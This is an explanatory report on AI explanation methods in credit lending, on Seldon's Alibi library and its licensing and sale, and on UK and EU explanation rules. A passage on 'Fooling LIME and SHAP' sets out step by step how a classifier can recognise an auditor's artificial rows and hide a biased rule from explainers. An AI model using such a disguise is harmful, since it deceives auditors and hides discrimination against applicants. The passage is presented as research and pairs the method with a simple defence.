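Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise developed a method at Seldon that works with any model and doesn't need a new search for each applicant (*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). It trains a neural network, called the actor, to propose counterfactuals. The training repeats these steps.

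1. The encoder compresses an applicant's row into a short list of numbers.
2. The actor changes these numbers, given the current decision, the desired decision and any limits on what may change.
3. The decoder turns the result back into a row, and the software forces it to respect the limits.
4. The lender's model scores the new row. The reward is 1 if the decision is the desired one and 0 otherwise.
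5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward.

The critic makes this work for decision trees. It is a neural network, so the software can use the critic's gradients to improve the actor even though the lender's model has none to offer. The actor minimises

Loss = −(reward predicted by the critic) + *λ*₁ × (size of the change) + *λ*₂ × (inconsistency)

where inconsistency measures how far the new row, compressed again, ends up from the numbers the actor proposed. A plausible row should come back almost unchanged.

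Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and five types of model. For up to 1,000 rows in each case, they picked a different outcome at random and tried to find a counterfactual that produced it. The table shows some results for US census data, where the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Success is the share of counterfactuals that produced the desired prediction, and lower numbers mean smaller changes.

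| Method | Success | Change in numerical columns | Change in categorical columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon's method | 98.6% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random changes (DiCE) | 99.9% | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| Nearest suitable training row | 91.0% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Rules from a simpler local model (LORE) | 18.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

LORE's small changes are weak evidence in its favour, because the researchers measured only successful counterfactuals and LORE may have succeeded mainly on easy cases. Random changes succeeded slightly more often than Seldon's method but altered the numerical columns about nine times as much. On forest cover data, Seldon's method succeeded only 86.8% of the time, while taking the nearest suitable training row always worked. However, a lender using that simpler method would show applicants another customer's record.

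Speed is the clearest advantage of Seldon's method. The researchers had to stop the rival methods after 10 seconds per row, whereas the trained actor produced all its counterfactuals within a few seconds. That time doesn't include training the actor, which takes 100,000 steps in the sample code in Seldon's *CFRL*. A lender that explains thousands of refusals a week could easily justify the training, but one that explains a handful probably could not. Either lender would also have to retrain the actor whenever it replaced its model.

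In their census experiments, Samoilescu and colleagues did not let the method change race, sex, marital status or family relationship, and they allowed age only to rise. These limits make sense for advice to an individual, but they also stop the method from showing whether a different race or sex would have changed the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to remove them.

The limits also don't guarantee sensible advice. In one of the paper's examples, a 40-year-old salesman who left education after high school would earn over $50,000 if he had a master's degree and a white-collar job, but his age stays at 40. In another, where the software searches for a lower income, a man with a master's degree becomes a school dropout, because the software had no rule that people can't lose a degree.

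Even a realistic counterfactual describes only the model, so making the change it describes may not make the applicant more likely to repay. The lender might also update its model while the applicant is still paying off a debt to qualify, and the new model might reject them anyway.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is another method of feature attribution. It starts with a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no useful information, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual applicant. At each point on the way it measures how fast the score changes with each input. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* gives the attribution of input *i* as

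*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F* ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ at the point *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)] d*α*

where *x* is the applicant, *b* is the baseline, *F* is the model's score and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In words, the attribution is the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient along the line.

The two-input example works here as well. Let *u* stand for income and *v* for debts, both running from 0 for the average applicant to 1 for this one, and suppose the model calculates

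*F* = 0.50 + 0.20*u* − 0.10*v* − 0.15*uv*

This formula gives the same four scores as before. The gradient for income is 0.20 − 0.15*v*, which falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.05 along the line and averages 0.125. The gradient for debts falls from −0.10 to −0.25 and averages −0.175. The attributions therefore equal the Shapley values.

The two methods can give different answers. If the last term were 0.15*u*²*v*, the four scores would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values. Integrated gradients would give +0.10 for income and −0.15 for debts, because the method also depends on the scores between the baseline and the applicant. Both pairs add up to −0.05 and neither is wrong, so a lender that reports one of them to an applicant has chosen between two reasonable definitions of a contribution.

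The method needs access to the model's internals because software calculates gradients by working backwards through the network's layers, using the weights and activations. In Alibi it works only with TensorFlow models. It takes less computation than Kernel SHAP because it uses 50 points along the line by default, and one gradient calculation at each point covers every input.

The baseline is the main source of trouble. Suppose a model distinguishes photographs taken by day from those taken at night, and the baseline is a black image. Black pixels equal the baseline, so *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero and they receive no credit, even though darkness identifies a night scene. The same can happen with a loan model, because Alibi's default baseline is zero in every column. If the model refuses an applicant for having zero years of credit history, and the column holds unscaled years, the attribution for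 credit history will be zero.

A baseline of average values avoids that mistake, but income then gets no attribution when an applicant's income is average. The line from baseline to applicant can also pass through impossible cases, such as someone who is 40% a homeowner, and the gradients at those points count as much as any others.

### Running explanations beside a live model

A data scientist can run Alibi on a laptop, but a lender that uses a model daily also needs to explain decisions the model has already made. In Seldon's platform, an explainer runs as a separate component. The data scientist fits it to training data and saves it as a file. A short configuration then specifies the file's location, the type of explainer and the name of the model to explain. Seldon's *Explainability* shows this setup for an anchor explainer on an income model. An explainer can also cover a whole pipeline,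 such as a model and the steps that prepare its data.

Seldon's *Tabular Explanations* shows the platform logging each request for a prediction. When a member of staff finds a request in the log and clicks "View explanation", the explainer sends altered versions of the row to the model and works out the explanation from the scores. The lender therefore needs computing power for explanations only when someone asks about a decision.

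These extra requests could slow down the model for new applicants, particularly if one Kernel SHAP explanation requires hundreds of thousands of requests. Seldon's sales page *Explainability+* recommends giving the explainer its own copy of the model. The lender then has to keep the two identical. If it updates the live model after refusing someone, an explanation from the new version may not match the decision.

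The platform offers fewer methods than the library. The demonstration for tabular data includes only anchors and Kernel SHAP. Seldon's *Model Explainers*, which documents an older version of the platform, also lists integrated gradients. Neither includes counterfactuals, so a lender that wanted to tell applicants what to change would probably have to run the library itself and connect it to its model.

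### What Alibi leaves out

None of these methods reconstructs the computation inside a neural network. Suppose a credit network calculates the ratio of debt to income and refuses anyone above a certain ratio. Shapley values would give one number for income and another for debt. An anchor might give a range for each, and a counterfactual might lower the debt. A person could perhaps guess from many such results that the network uses a ratio, but no result would identify the part of the network that calculates it.

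Integrated gradients comes closest to mechanistic interpretability, because Alibi can apply it to a layer inside the network and score each of that layer's values. The scores show how much the values contributed to the output, but not what they represent or how earlier layers produced them. When it scores the inputs, the method satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks that always give the same outputs must receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. These attributions therefore can't show how a network computes its output. This is reasonable if a lender wants to justify a decision, but mechanistic interpretability is concerned with those internal differences.

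### Large language models

Alibi handles classification and regression, so it suits a language model best when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. A bank might use such a model to sort customer messages into complaints and everything else. An anchor would then be a set of words, such as "charged" and "twice", that almost always keeps a message in the "complaint" group.

To test such a rule, Alibi has to replace the other words in the message without producing nonsense. It can insert a marker for an unknown word, choose similar words, or have a language model fill the gaps. The language model can be DistilBERT, BERT or RoBERTa, which all date from 2018 or 2019. These can fill gaps in a short message well enough, but each test also requires a prediction from the model being explained. If that model is large and the bank pays for each use, explaining its prediction for one long message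 could be expensive.

Integrated gradients can also score the words in a text. There is no halfway point between two words, so the method works on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell hosted language models don't normally provide. Many models with downloadable weights run on PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow. In 2021, Klaise and colleagues called equal support for PyTorch a key goal, but Alibi's version of the method still requires TensorFlow.

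Free-form answers are harder to explain, because a language model writes them one token at a time and each token is a separate prediction. Other software can attribute such predictions to the words of a prompt, and Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* describes one library that scores individual tokens. But a 300-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt would produce at least 300,000 scores. Someone would still have to decide which of the 300 predictions mattered, and whether a customer asking about the reply wanted individual words explained at all.

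## Why did Seldon start charging for Alibi, and what became of it?

Seldon gave Alibi away for almost five years. In January 2024 it began charging most organisations that used new versions on live models, because it thought its free software was worth far more to users than it earned for the company. Few organisations appear to have paid, and by 2025 Seldon had almost stopped developing the library.

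### Giving software away to sell other software

Seldon followed a business model called open core, in which a company gives away a useful product and charges for additions to it. For example, a data scientist at a lender could download Seldon Core, which deploys and manages models, to put one credit model into use. Because the download was free, nobody had to approve a purchase. A few years later, the lender might have dozens of models running on Core and want technical support, a record of every change and control over who could release a new version. Seldon sold these extras in its paid products, Core+ and Enterprise Platform.

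Alibi brought Seldon to the attention of data scientists. It also made the paid platform more useful, because customers could run an explainer beside a live model.

An open-core company has to decide how much of its software to give away. If the free product does too little, few people adopt it, but if it does everything a lender needs, the lender has little reason to buy the extras. Seldon had released Core and Alibi under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software, so a consultancy could charge a bank for setting up Alibi without paying Seldon anything.

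Investors financed Seldon while it looked for paying customers. It raised €3 million in 2019, £7.1 million in November 2020 from a group led by AlbionVC and Cambridge Innovation Capital, and $20 million in March 2023 from a group led by Bright Pixel. At the exchange rates of the time, these rounds add up to about $33 million, the total SiliconANGLE reports.

Explanation was still a prominent part of Seldon's pitch in 2023. That year's funding announcement, FF News' *Seldon Secures $20 Million in Series B Funding Led by Bright Pixel*, describes a platform for deploying, managing, monitoring and explaining models, and quotes a Bright Pixel director praising Seldon for making models easier to deploy and explain. According to the announcement, Seldon's customers included PayPal, Johnson & Johnson, Audi and Experian, and installations of its open-source software had grown by 400% a year since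 the 2020 round.

Seldon's income was small by comparison. Endole's *Seldon Technologies Limited*, a page of data from the company's accounts, implies a turnover of about £1.6 million in the year to March 2024, when Seldon had 54 employees. That is about £30,000 per employee, less than most software engineers in London earn.

### The change of licence

On 22 January, Seldon (2024) announced that it was moving all future releases of Core and Alibi to the Business Source License 1.1 (BSL), which the database company MariaDB created. Seldon argued that the value of Core and Alibi was "no longer commensurate" with what it charged. It also wanted more control over how others made money from them, and hoped to "reduce the threat of others benefitting from our efforts", though it didn't name anyone who had done so.

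The history of Alibi's code gives this complaint some support. Companies could use the library freely, but Seldon paid for almost all the work on it. Ecosyste.ms' *alibi*, a page of statistics about the library, lists 581 changes to the code up to about 2023. Janis Klaise, the first author of the Alibi paper, made 333 of them. All but about a dozen of the rest came from the library's other listed authors or from a bot that updates the outside software Alibi depends on.

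Seldon's finances and management probably also influenced the decision, although the announcement doesn't mention them. According to Endole's *Seldon*, a new chief executive had joined in October 2023, and the founder, Alex Housley, had become head of products and technology.

The new terms affected only the middle of Seldon's range.

| Product | Purpose | Before 22 January 2024 | New releases after that date |
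|---|---|---|---|
| MLServer | Runs a model so that other programs can request predictions | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Core 1 and Core 2 | Deploy and manage models | Apache 2.0 | BSL, with payment for production use |
| Alibi Explain and Alibi Detect | Explain predictions and detect drift | Apache 2.0 | BSL, with payment for production use |
| Core+ and Enterprise Platform | Add support, auditing and other controls | Paid | Paid |

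Under the BSL, anyone can still read, copy and change the code, and use it for free in development and testing. Seldon defines production use in its *Licensing FAQs* as running the software with any model that has gone beyond those stages. A lender's analysts can use Alibi for free before launch to check which features a credit model relies on, but the lender needs a paid licence if they use it to explain a refusal after launch, even if an analyst runs the explanation on a laptop.

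Seldon listed the price as £15,000 or $18,000 a year and accepted credit cards. One licence covered both Alibi libraries, but customers needed a separate agreement to build Alibi into products they sold to others.

Non-profit educational institutions were an exception, but other charities were not. A university, for example, could use Alibi for free on a live model that predicted which students might drop out, as long as it didn't sell the software or include it in something it sold.

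### Which versions are open source?

Alibi Explain is source-available from version 0.9.5 onwards, and Alibi Detect from version 0.11.5. These versions aren't open source in the usual sense, because an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose, including business. Seldon accepted this and marketed them as "Free & Open" instead. That label is confusing, because most businesses had to pay to use the software in production.

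Earlier versions remain under Apache 2.0. Seldon's FAQs include a question about them, but the answer is only "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. However, Seldon announced the change only for future releases, and the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are irrevocable. A lender can therefore keep using an older version on live models without paying, and anyone can develop that version further and give the result away.

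The newer versions will also become open source, because each one converts to Apache 2.0 four years after its release. Version 0.9.6 of Alibi Explain came out on 18 April 2024, so it converts on 18 April 2028. By then it will be badly out of date unless someone maintains it, because the Python packages it relies on keep changing.

### Reasons not to pay

Most potential customers had a cheaper option. A lender already using an older version could keep it. The first paid version was the next in a long series of small updates, so the lender would have lost little at first. Over time it would have missed bug and security fixes, but £15,000 a year is a lot to pay for those.

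A lender that wanted only Shapley values could run the free SHAP package directly, which Alibi itself installs only as an optional extra. Free software also existed for counterfactuals, including DiCE, one of the rivals Seldon's researchers had tested. Alibi's advantage was offering many methods through one interface, which matters most to a team that uses several.

Seldon also had few ways to enforce the licence. People could install the new versions as before, and Seldon offered a ten-second survey to help organisations work out whether they needed to pay. A bank with a careful legal department would probably have complied, but a small company might never have noticed the change.

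Some buyers may have wanted more than permission to use the code. The sales page also advertised a service agreement and connections to other systems that Seldon would maintain, which could matter to a bank that doesn't allow unsupported software near its live models. But a bank like that might well prefer to buy support for its whole platform, including explanations.

Seldon hasn't published how many Alibi licences it sold, but a rough estimate is possible from its accounts. Turnover rose by £255,000 to £1.87 million in the year to March 2025, the first full financial year after the change. If the entire increase came from Alibi at the listed price, Seldon would have sold 17 licences. It could have sold more if its other income fell, but it also began charging for Core on the same day, and Core probably accounts for some of the increase.

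Alibi had about 13,500 downloads a month in 2025. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users was much lower. But even 135 organisations paying £15,000 each would have brought in about £2 million, more than Seldon's turnover.

### Alibi after the change

Ecosyste.ms listed 33 releases of Alibi Explain as of about August 2025. All but two came out before the licence changed, and the last, 0.9.6, came out less than three months after.

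Work on the code had also slowed sharply. In a year ending in about 2023, eight contributors made 191 changes. In a year ending in about 2025, Seldon received 30 proposed sets of changes, 22 of them from bots, and accepted seven. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one accepted proposal can contain many changes, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. Someone was still updating the code in about August 2025, so Seldon hadn't abandoned the library completely.

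Interest in the library lasted longer than its development. By then 2,551 people had starred it on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, about 150 of them in the latest year. Stars work like bookmarks and accumulate even when a project isn't being developed, so they don't show whether businesses stopped using Alibi after the change.

The slowdown probably had more to do with a shortage of money than with the licence, because Seldon's own staff had always done most of the work and could have continued. Seldon had 31 employees in the year to March 2025, down from 54 the year before. Its cash fell from about £5 million to £1.6 million over the same period, and at that rate it would have run out in less than six months. Seldon kept going for longer, probably because its payroll was smaller and it was still issuing shares. One of its investors, a fund managed by AlbionVC, put in another £35,000,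 according to Albion Enterprise VCT's *Interim Management Report*, which gives the fund's holdings at the end of 2025.

### The sale to TrueFoundry

On 24 June 2026, TrueFoundry (2026) announced that it had acquired Seldon, but didn't disclose the price. TrueFoundry, based in San Francisco, sells software that companies use to run models and control AI agents. Both companies had built their products on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, which should make it easier for Seldon's customers to switch.

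Accounts differ on what TrueFoundry bought. SiliconANGLE reports that it acquired the company, Seldon Technologies Ltd. Bajaj, TrueFoundry's chief executive, wrote a month later that it had acquired Seldon's "business and customers". In that kind of purchase, the buyer takes the contracts, code and other assets it wants, while the original company stays with its shareholders, along with any debts the buyer doesn't take on. Bajaj's wording is probably more accurate because he runs the company that made the purchase.

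At least one investor seems to have made little from the sale. Albion Enterprise VCT's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) lists the same AlbionVC fund's investments in order of value. Seldon isn't among those that had any value on that date, less than three months before the announcement. The fund had therefore either disposed of its shares or decided they were worth nothing. It probably didn't sell them at a profit, because the chairman's account of the year's successful sales doesn't mention Seldon.

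It is unclear what happened to Seldon's legal entity. *Company Overview for SELDON TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (09188032)*, from the official Companies House register, listed it as active in November 2024, and Endole still did in October 2025. Its accounts for the year to March 2026 are due by 31 December 2026. If it files them, they may show what it sold and what remained.

In the post, Bajaj promises Seldon's customers that their models will keep running, but on TrueFoundry's platform, with support from TrueFoundry while they move. Bajaj names Best Buy, Verizon and PayPal among the companies that rely on Seldon to run models in real time. The rest of the post is mostly about agents, which TrueFoundry offers to "govern" by controlling and recording the models and tools they use. These records could show when an agent called a credit model, but not why the model refused an applicant.

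Bajaj doesn't mention Alibi, and it is unclear who maintains the library now. If TrueFoundry acquired the copyright along with the business, it can sell licences, change the terms or make the later versions free. If the copyright stayed with Seldon Technologies, a lender that wanted a licence would have to buy it from a company that may no longer have any staff. Users of the older versions aren't affected, because their rights under Apache 2.0 don't depend on who owns the code.

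### Selling explanation alone or as part of a platform

Seldon offered Alibi both under its own licence and as a module for Core+, the paid version of its deployment system. It didn't name a customer that had bought Alibi alone. When it announced the new licence, Seldon described Core as the software behind the vast majority of its users' models, and said people used Alibi alongside it.

Deployment software is easier to charge for than an explanation library because it is harder to remove. A lender's deployment system runs its credit model on every loan application, so replacing the system means moving live models without interrupting business. An explanation library runs only when someone asks for the reason behind a decision. If the lender uses it for Shapley values, a programmer could probably switch to SHAP in a few days. A buyer such as TrueFoundry can therefore expect deployment customers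 to stay for years.

Alibi might still have supported a much smaller business. If two engineers cost £200,000 a year, 14 licences would have paid for them. They could have kept the library up to date, but a business that size would have been of little interest to investors who had put in $33 million.

Seldon's experience is weaker evidence about whether companies would pay for explanations if they had no free alternative. Its customers could legally keep an almost identical version of Alibi free, and Seldon had few staff left to improve the paid version. A company that had charged from the start, or had kept adding methods that free libraries lacked, might have found more buyers.

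## What do companies that pay for explanations need them for?

Several departments at a lender may want to explain the same loan refusal, and a good explanation for one can be useless to another. The law requires some of them to give reasons but gives little guidance on how to find them.

### Who wants the explanation inside a lender

Suppose the lender's model has refused the applicant on £180,000 a year because of recent debt collection accounts. The model's developers would use an explanation to look for faults. If these accounts lower the scores of high earners as much as everyone else's, the training data may have contained too few high earners, and the developers could add more of their records. They might run thousands of explanations before launch, so they can tolerate some rough ones. They can also install a free library themselves, so they are unlikely to pay a vendor.

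Risk staff decide whether the model is fit for use. They would check whether similar applicants receive similar reasons, and whether running the explanation twice gives the same result. Internal auditors check whether the lender followed its own procedures. If they review the refusal six months later, they need the version of the model that made it, the applicant's data from when it was made, and the name of the person who approved the model. Shapley values are of little use to them without those records.

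Customer service staff need a sentence or two to send to the applicant. "We found two debt collection accounts from the past 24 months" lets the applicant check the record and object if the accounts belong to someone else. In the experiment by Belton and colleagues, explanations also helped people notice wrong entries. The lender's lawyers would ask whether the sentence is true, whether it reveals a trade secret, and whether it matches the reason in the risk department's files.

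An explanation library mainly serves developers, but most of the pressure to explain falls on other departments. Those departments need records, approvals and letters as well as an algorithm, which may be another reason Alibi was hard to sell on its own.

### What British rules require

Data-protection law gives the applicant the most direct claim to an explanation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, Britain's main data-protection law. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. An online loan refusal that nobody reviewed would normally meet both tests.

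The old law generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions. The new law is more permissive but requires safeguards, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new law took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

The safeguards are in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. The lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person look at it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, covers what that information should include in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft as requiring information specific to each decision, so a general notice that the lender consults credit records would not be enough. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO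 consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

Article 22C doesn't require any particular technical method, such as Shapley values. A lender that adds up points on a scorecard can read the reason for a decision off the card. But a lender whose model contains several hundred decision trees must work out which facts mattered before it can tell the applicant, and will probably need software to do so. The law therefore creates demand for explanation software only indirectly, among firms whose models are hard to read.

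A lender can avoid the Article 22C duties by having a member of staff play a real part in reviewing each decision. The reviewer needs grounds for disagreeing with the model, which an explanation could supply. But it could also make the reviewer's judgement worse, as explanations did for members of the public in Belton and colleagues' experiment.

Banks have further duties to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. Its model-risk principles, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must list their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them. The principles aren't specific to any technology, but the regulator deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. For example,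 a bank can consider a model's explainability when judging how complex the model is.

SS1/23 doesn't require a particular explanation method either. A bank could control an opaque model through testing, monitoring and limits on its use. But a model that is hard to explain may fall into a higher risk class and need more validation, so a good explanation could save the bank money. These principles give the refused applicant no rights.

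The FCA, which regulates how lenders treat customers, has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to a law firm's analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they cover vulnerable customers, accountability and operational resilience, and firms should expect closer supervision and be ready to produce evidence. The examples also cover the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes and communicate in a way customers can understand. A clear sentence about debt collection accounts would do more to meet that duty than a chart of attributions.

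### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to British lenders that use AI to assess customers in the EU. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. This is closer to a technical requirement than anything in the British rules, but the developer can still choose how to meet it, for example by building a simple model.

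Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a refused applicant the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a person made the final decision, as long as that person relied on the system's output. Article 22C of the UK GDPR is narrower in this respect. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

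The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but that article relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the rules the Commission wanted to postpone.

EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

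The Court ruled that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

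The Court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, the one kind that Seldon's platform apparently left to the separate library.

The word "actually" also means that a lender that sends a plausible reason has not complied if the model refused the applicant for a different one, so the accuracy of the explanation method becomes a legal concern. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account, and British law gives people a similar right to information about the logic of a decision.

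### What financial firms use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% had at least one explanation method and over half had three or more. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs across the whole model, and Shapley values (64%).

These figures suggest that the market for a library like Alibi was small. If 64% of the AI users calculated Shapley values, that is about 57 firms. If all of them had bought a licence at Seldon's price of £15,000 a year, they would have paid Seldon about £855,000 a year. The survey left out many smaller firms but covered many of the most likely buyers.

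Explanation methods had not given most firms a full understanding of their systems. Only 34% of the firms that used or planned to use AI reported a complete understanding of it, while 46% reported a partial one. The survey attributes this largely to models bought from outside suppliers. The share of AI systems that came from outside has since risen from 33% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a report on the Bank of England's 2026 edition of the survey. Among the systems that firms consider most important, it rose from 35% to 53%. (The regulators warn against close comparison, because the 2026 survey covered 196 firms and asked about a different range of uses.)

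Even if a lender can run a black-box method on a supplier's model, only the supplier can tell it what data the model was trained on or whether the model has changed. In 2026, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on their use of outside AI, and they may need better contracts with suppliers more than better algorithms.

Many firms would presumably want to understand their models even if no regulator asked them to. In the 2024 survey, 54% of firms called transparency and explainability a medium or large constraint on their use of AI, compared with 52% for data protection and 26% for the Consumer Duty.

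### Whether the methods give the right reasons

A lender that uses two methods to explain why its model refused a loan may get two different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on four datasets, one of which contained records of German borrowers. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a row of data, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple formula to the results.

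One of their measures looks at the *k* most important features according to each method:

Feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) ÷ *k*

Suppose SHAP gives the applicant's top three features as debts, recent applications and income, and LIME gives debts, income and card use. Two features appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it has the same position on both lists. Only debts does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues found that some pairs of methods agreed closely and others hardly at all. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between methods and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite.

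The two methods may disagree because they define a contribution differently, so neither is necessarily wrong. But a refusal letter usually gives only a few reasons. If the lender can change those reasons by switching methods, it will struggle to show that they were the ones "actually applied".

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided solely on race or sex and then disguised them. The disguise worked because both methods test a model on artificial rows, which a second model can learn to recognise by their unlikely combinations of values.

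The disguised classifier works as follows.

1. It checks whether a row looks like a real person or an artificial one.
2. If the row looks real, it applies the biased rule.
3. If the row looks artificial, it applies a harmless rule, such as one based on loan payments as a share of income.

Suppose an auditor's software submits 1,000 artificial rows and the classifier recognises 950 of them as artificial. It applies the biased rule to only the other 50, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule, even though the classifier almost always applies the biased one to real applicants.

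Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German borrowers. The disguise worked best against LIME, which typically ranked the harmless feature as the most important. It worked less well against SHAP, but still often succeeded. A lender is unlikely to build such a model by accident, so the study matters most to those who have to trust explanations of a model someone else controls, such as auditors or firms that buy credit scores.

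As a simple defence, the auditor can compare refusal rates for real men and women with similar finances. The classifier has to apply its biased rule to real applicants, so the comparison should reveal the bias. This requires no explanation method, only records of past decisions and of each applicant's sex.

These methods can also give misleading results when nobody has designed the model to produce them. At a roundtable in October 2025, the Bank of England (2025), which supervises banks' models, presented research by two of its staff, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, on popular explanation methods of the kind most banks used. When features are correlated, as they usually are in large real datasets, the most important ones can shift in the ranking and fall below less relevant ones. Credit data contain many such correlations. The presentation concluded that these methods are "likely to mislead"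 about which features matter, and therefore about how the model behaves.

Even an accurate explanation helps only if people read it correctly. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two kinds of explanation tool, one of them SHAP, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A lender would rely on specialists like these to interpret explanations for everyone else. These findings and those of Belton and colleagues are a reason to doubt that explanations reliably help people catch a model's mistakes.

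Most of this evidence concerns a person looking at one explanation and deciding whether to trust it. Developers who search thousands of explanations for anomalies can confirm a suspected fault by testing the model directly, so a method that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to them.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders and courts should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard, instead of trying to explain complicated ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because it would then be the same model. If a simple rule agrees with the model's decisions 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant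 in ten, and nobody knows which one.

This argument is strongest against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME. An exact Shapley value summarises the model's behaviour in a number rather than imitating the model, so it can't be wrong in that way. But people may read more into the number than it means.

Rudin also denies that simple models are usually less accurate than complicated ones on tables with meaningful columns. The evidence includes a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a complicated model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and found it about as accurate as the complicated ones.

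Lenders have a financial reason to prefer a complicated model that is even slightly more accurate than a simple one. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses £3,000 on each default. If a complicated model lowers the default rate from 4.0% to 3.9%, it prevents 100 defaults and saves £300,000, enough to pay for 20 Alibi licences. In the 2024 survey, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, by far the largest share, which suggests that many firms do choose complicated models.

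But a lender should measure that gain instead of assuming it. It can train a scorecard and a boosted model on the same past loans and compare them on later ones. If the difference is too small to matter, the scorecard is the better choice, because customer service staff can read the reason for a refusal directly from it, without relying on an explanation method that might be wrong.

A readable model can still be a bad one, like the short decision tree that wrongly refused the applicant on £180,000. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee a single reason for a refusal. Two scorecards with the same overall accuracy could refuse the same applicant, one for old debts and the other for recent applications. A lender that has to read payslips or customers' letters can't do it with a scorecard.

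In a mid-2026 survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks, sponsored the survey. Executives would also find it harder to defend this trade to a regulator than to consider it.

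### What language models and agents have changed

By 2026, generative AI, including language models, made up 56% of the AI systems that British financial firms reported, according to DIGIT. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9% used or expected to use them for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, so an agent is still unlikely to refuse a loan on its own.

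An AI agent may well take part in a lending decision. Suppose it reads the applicant's payslip, enters the income into the credit model and drafts the refusal letter. If it reads £180,000 as £18,000, Shapley values for the credit model will correctly show that low income counted against the applicant. The letter might also give a reason that sounds sensible but played no part in the decision. To find either mistake, the lender needs a record of what the agent read, entered into the model and wrote.

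At a Bank of England (2026) roundtable in February, several participants said the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Several also expected the usual way of validating models to become unsustainable as AI agents become more common.

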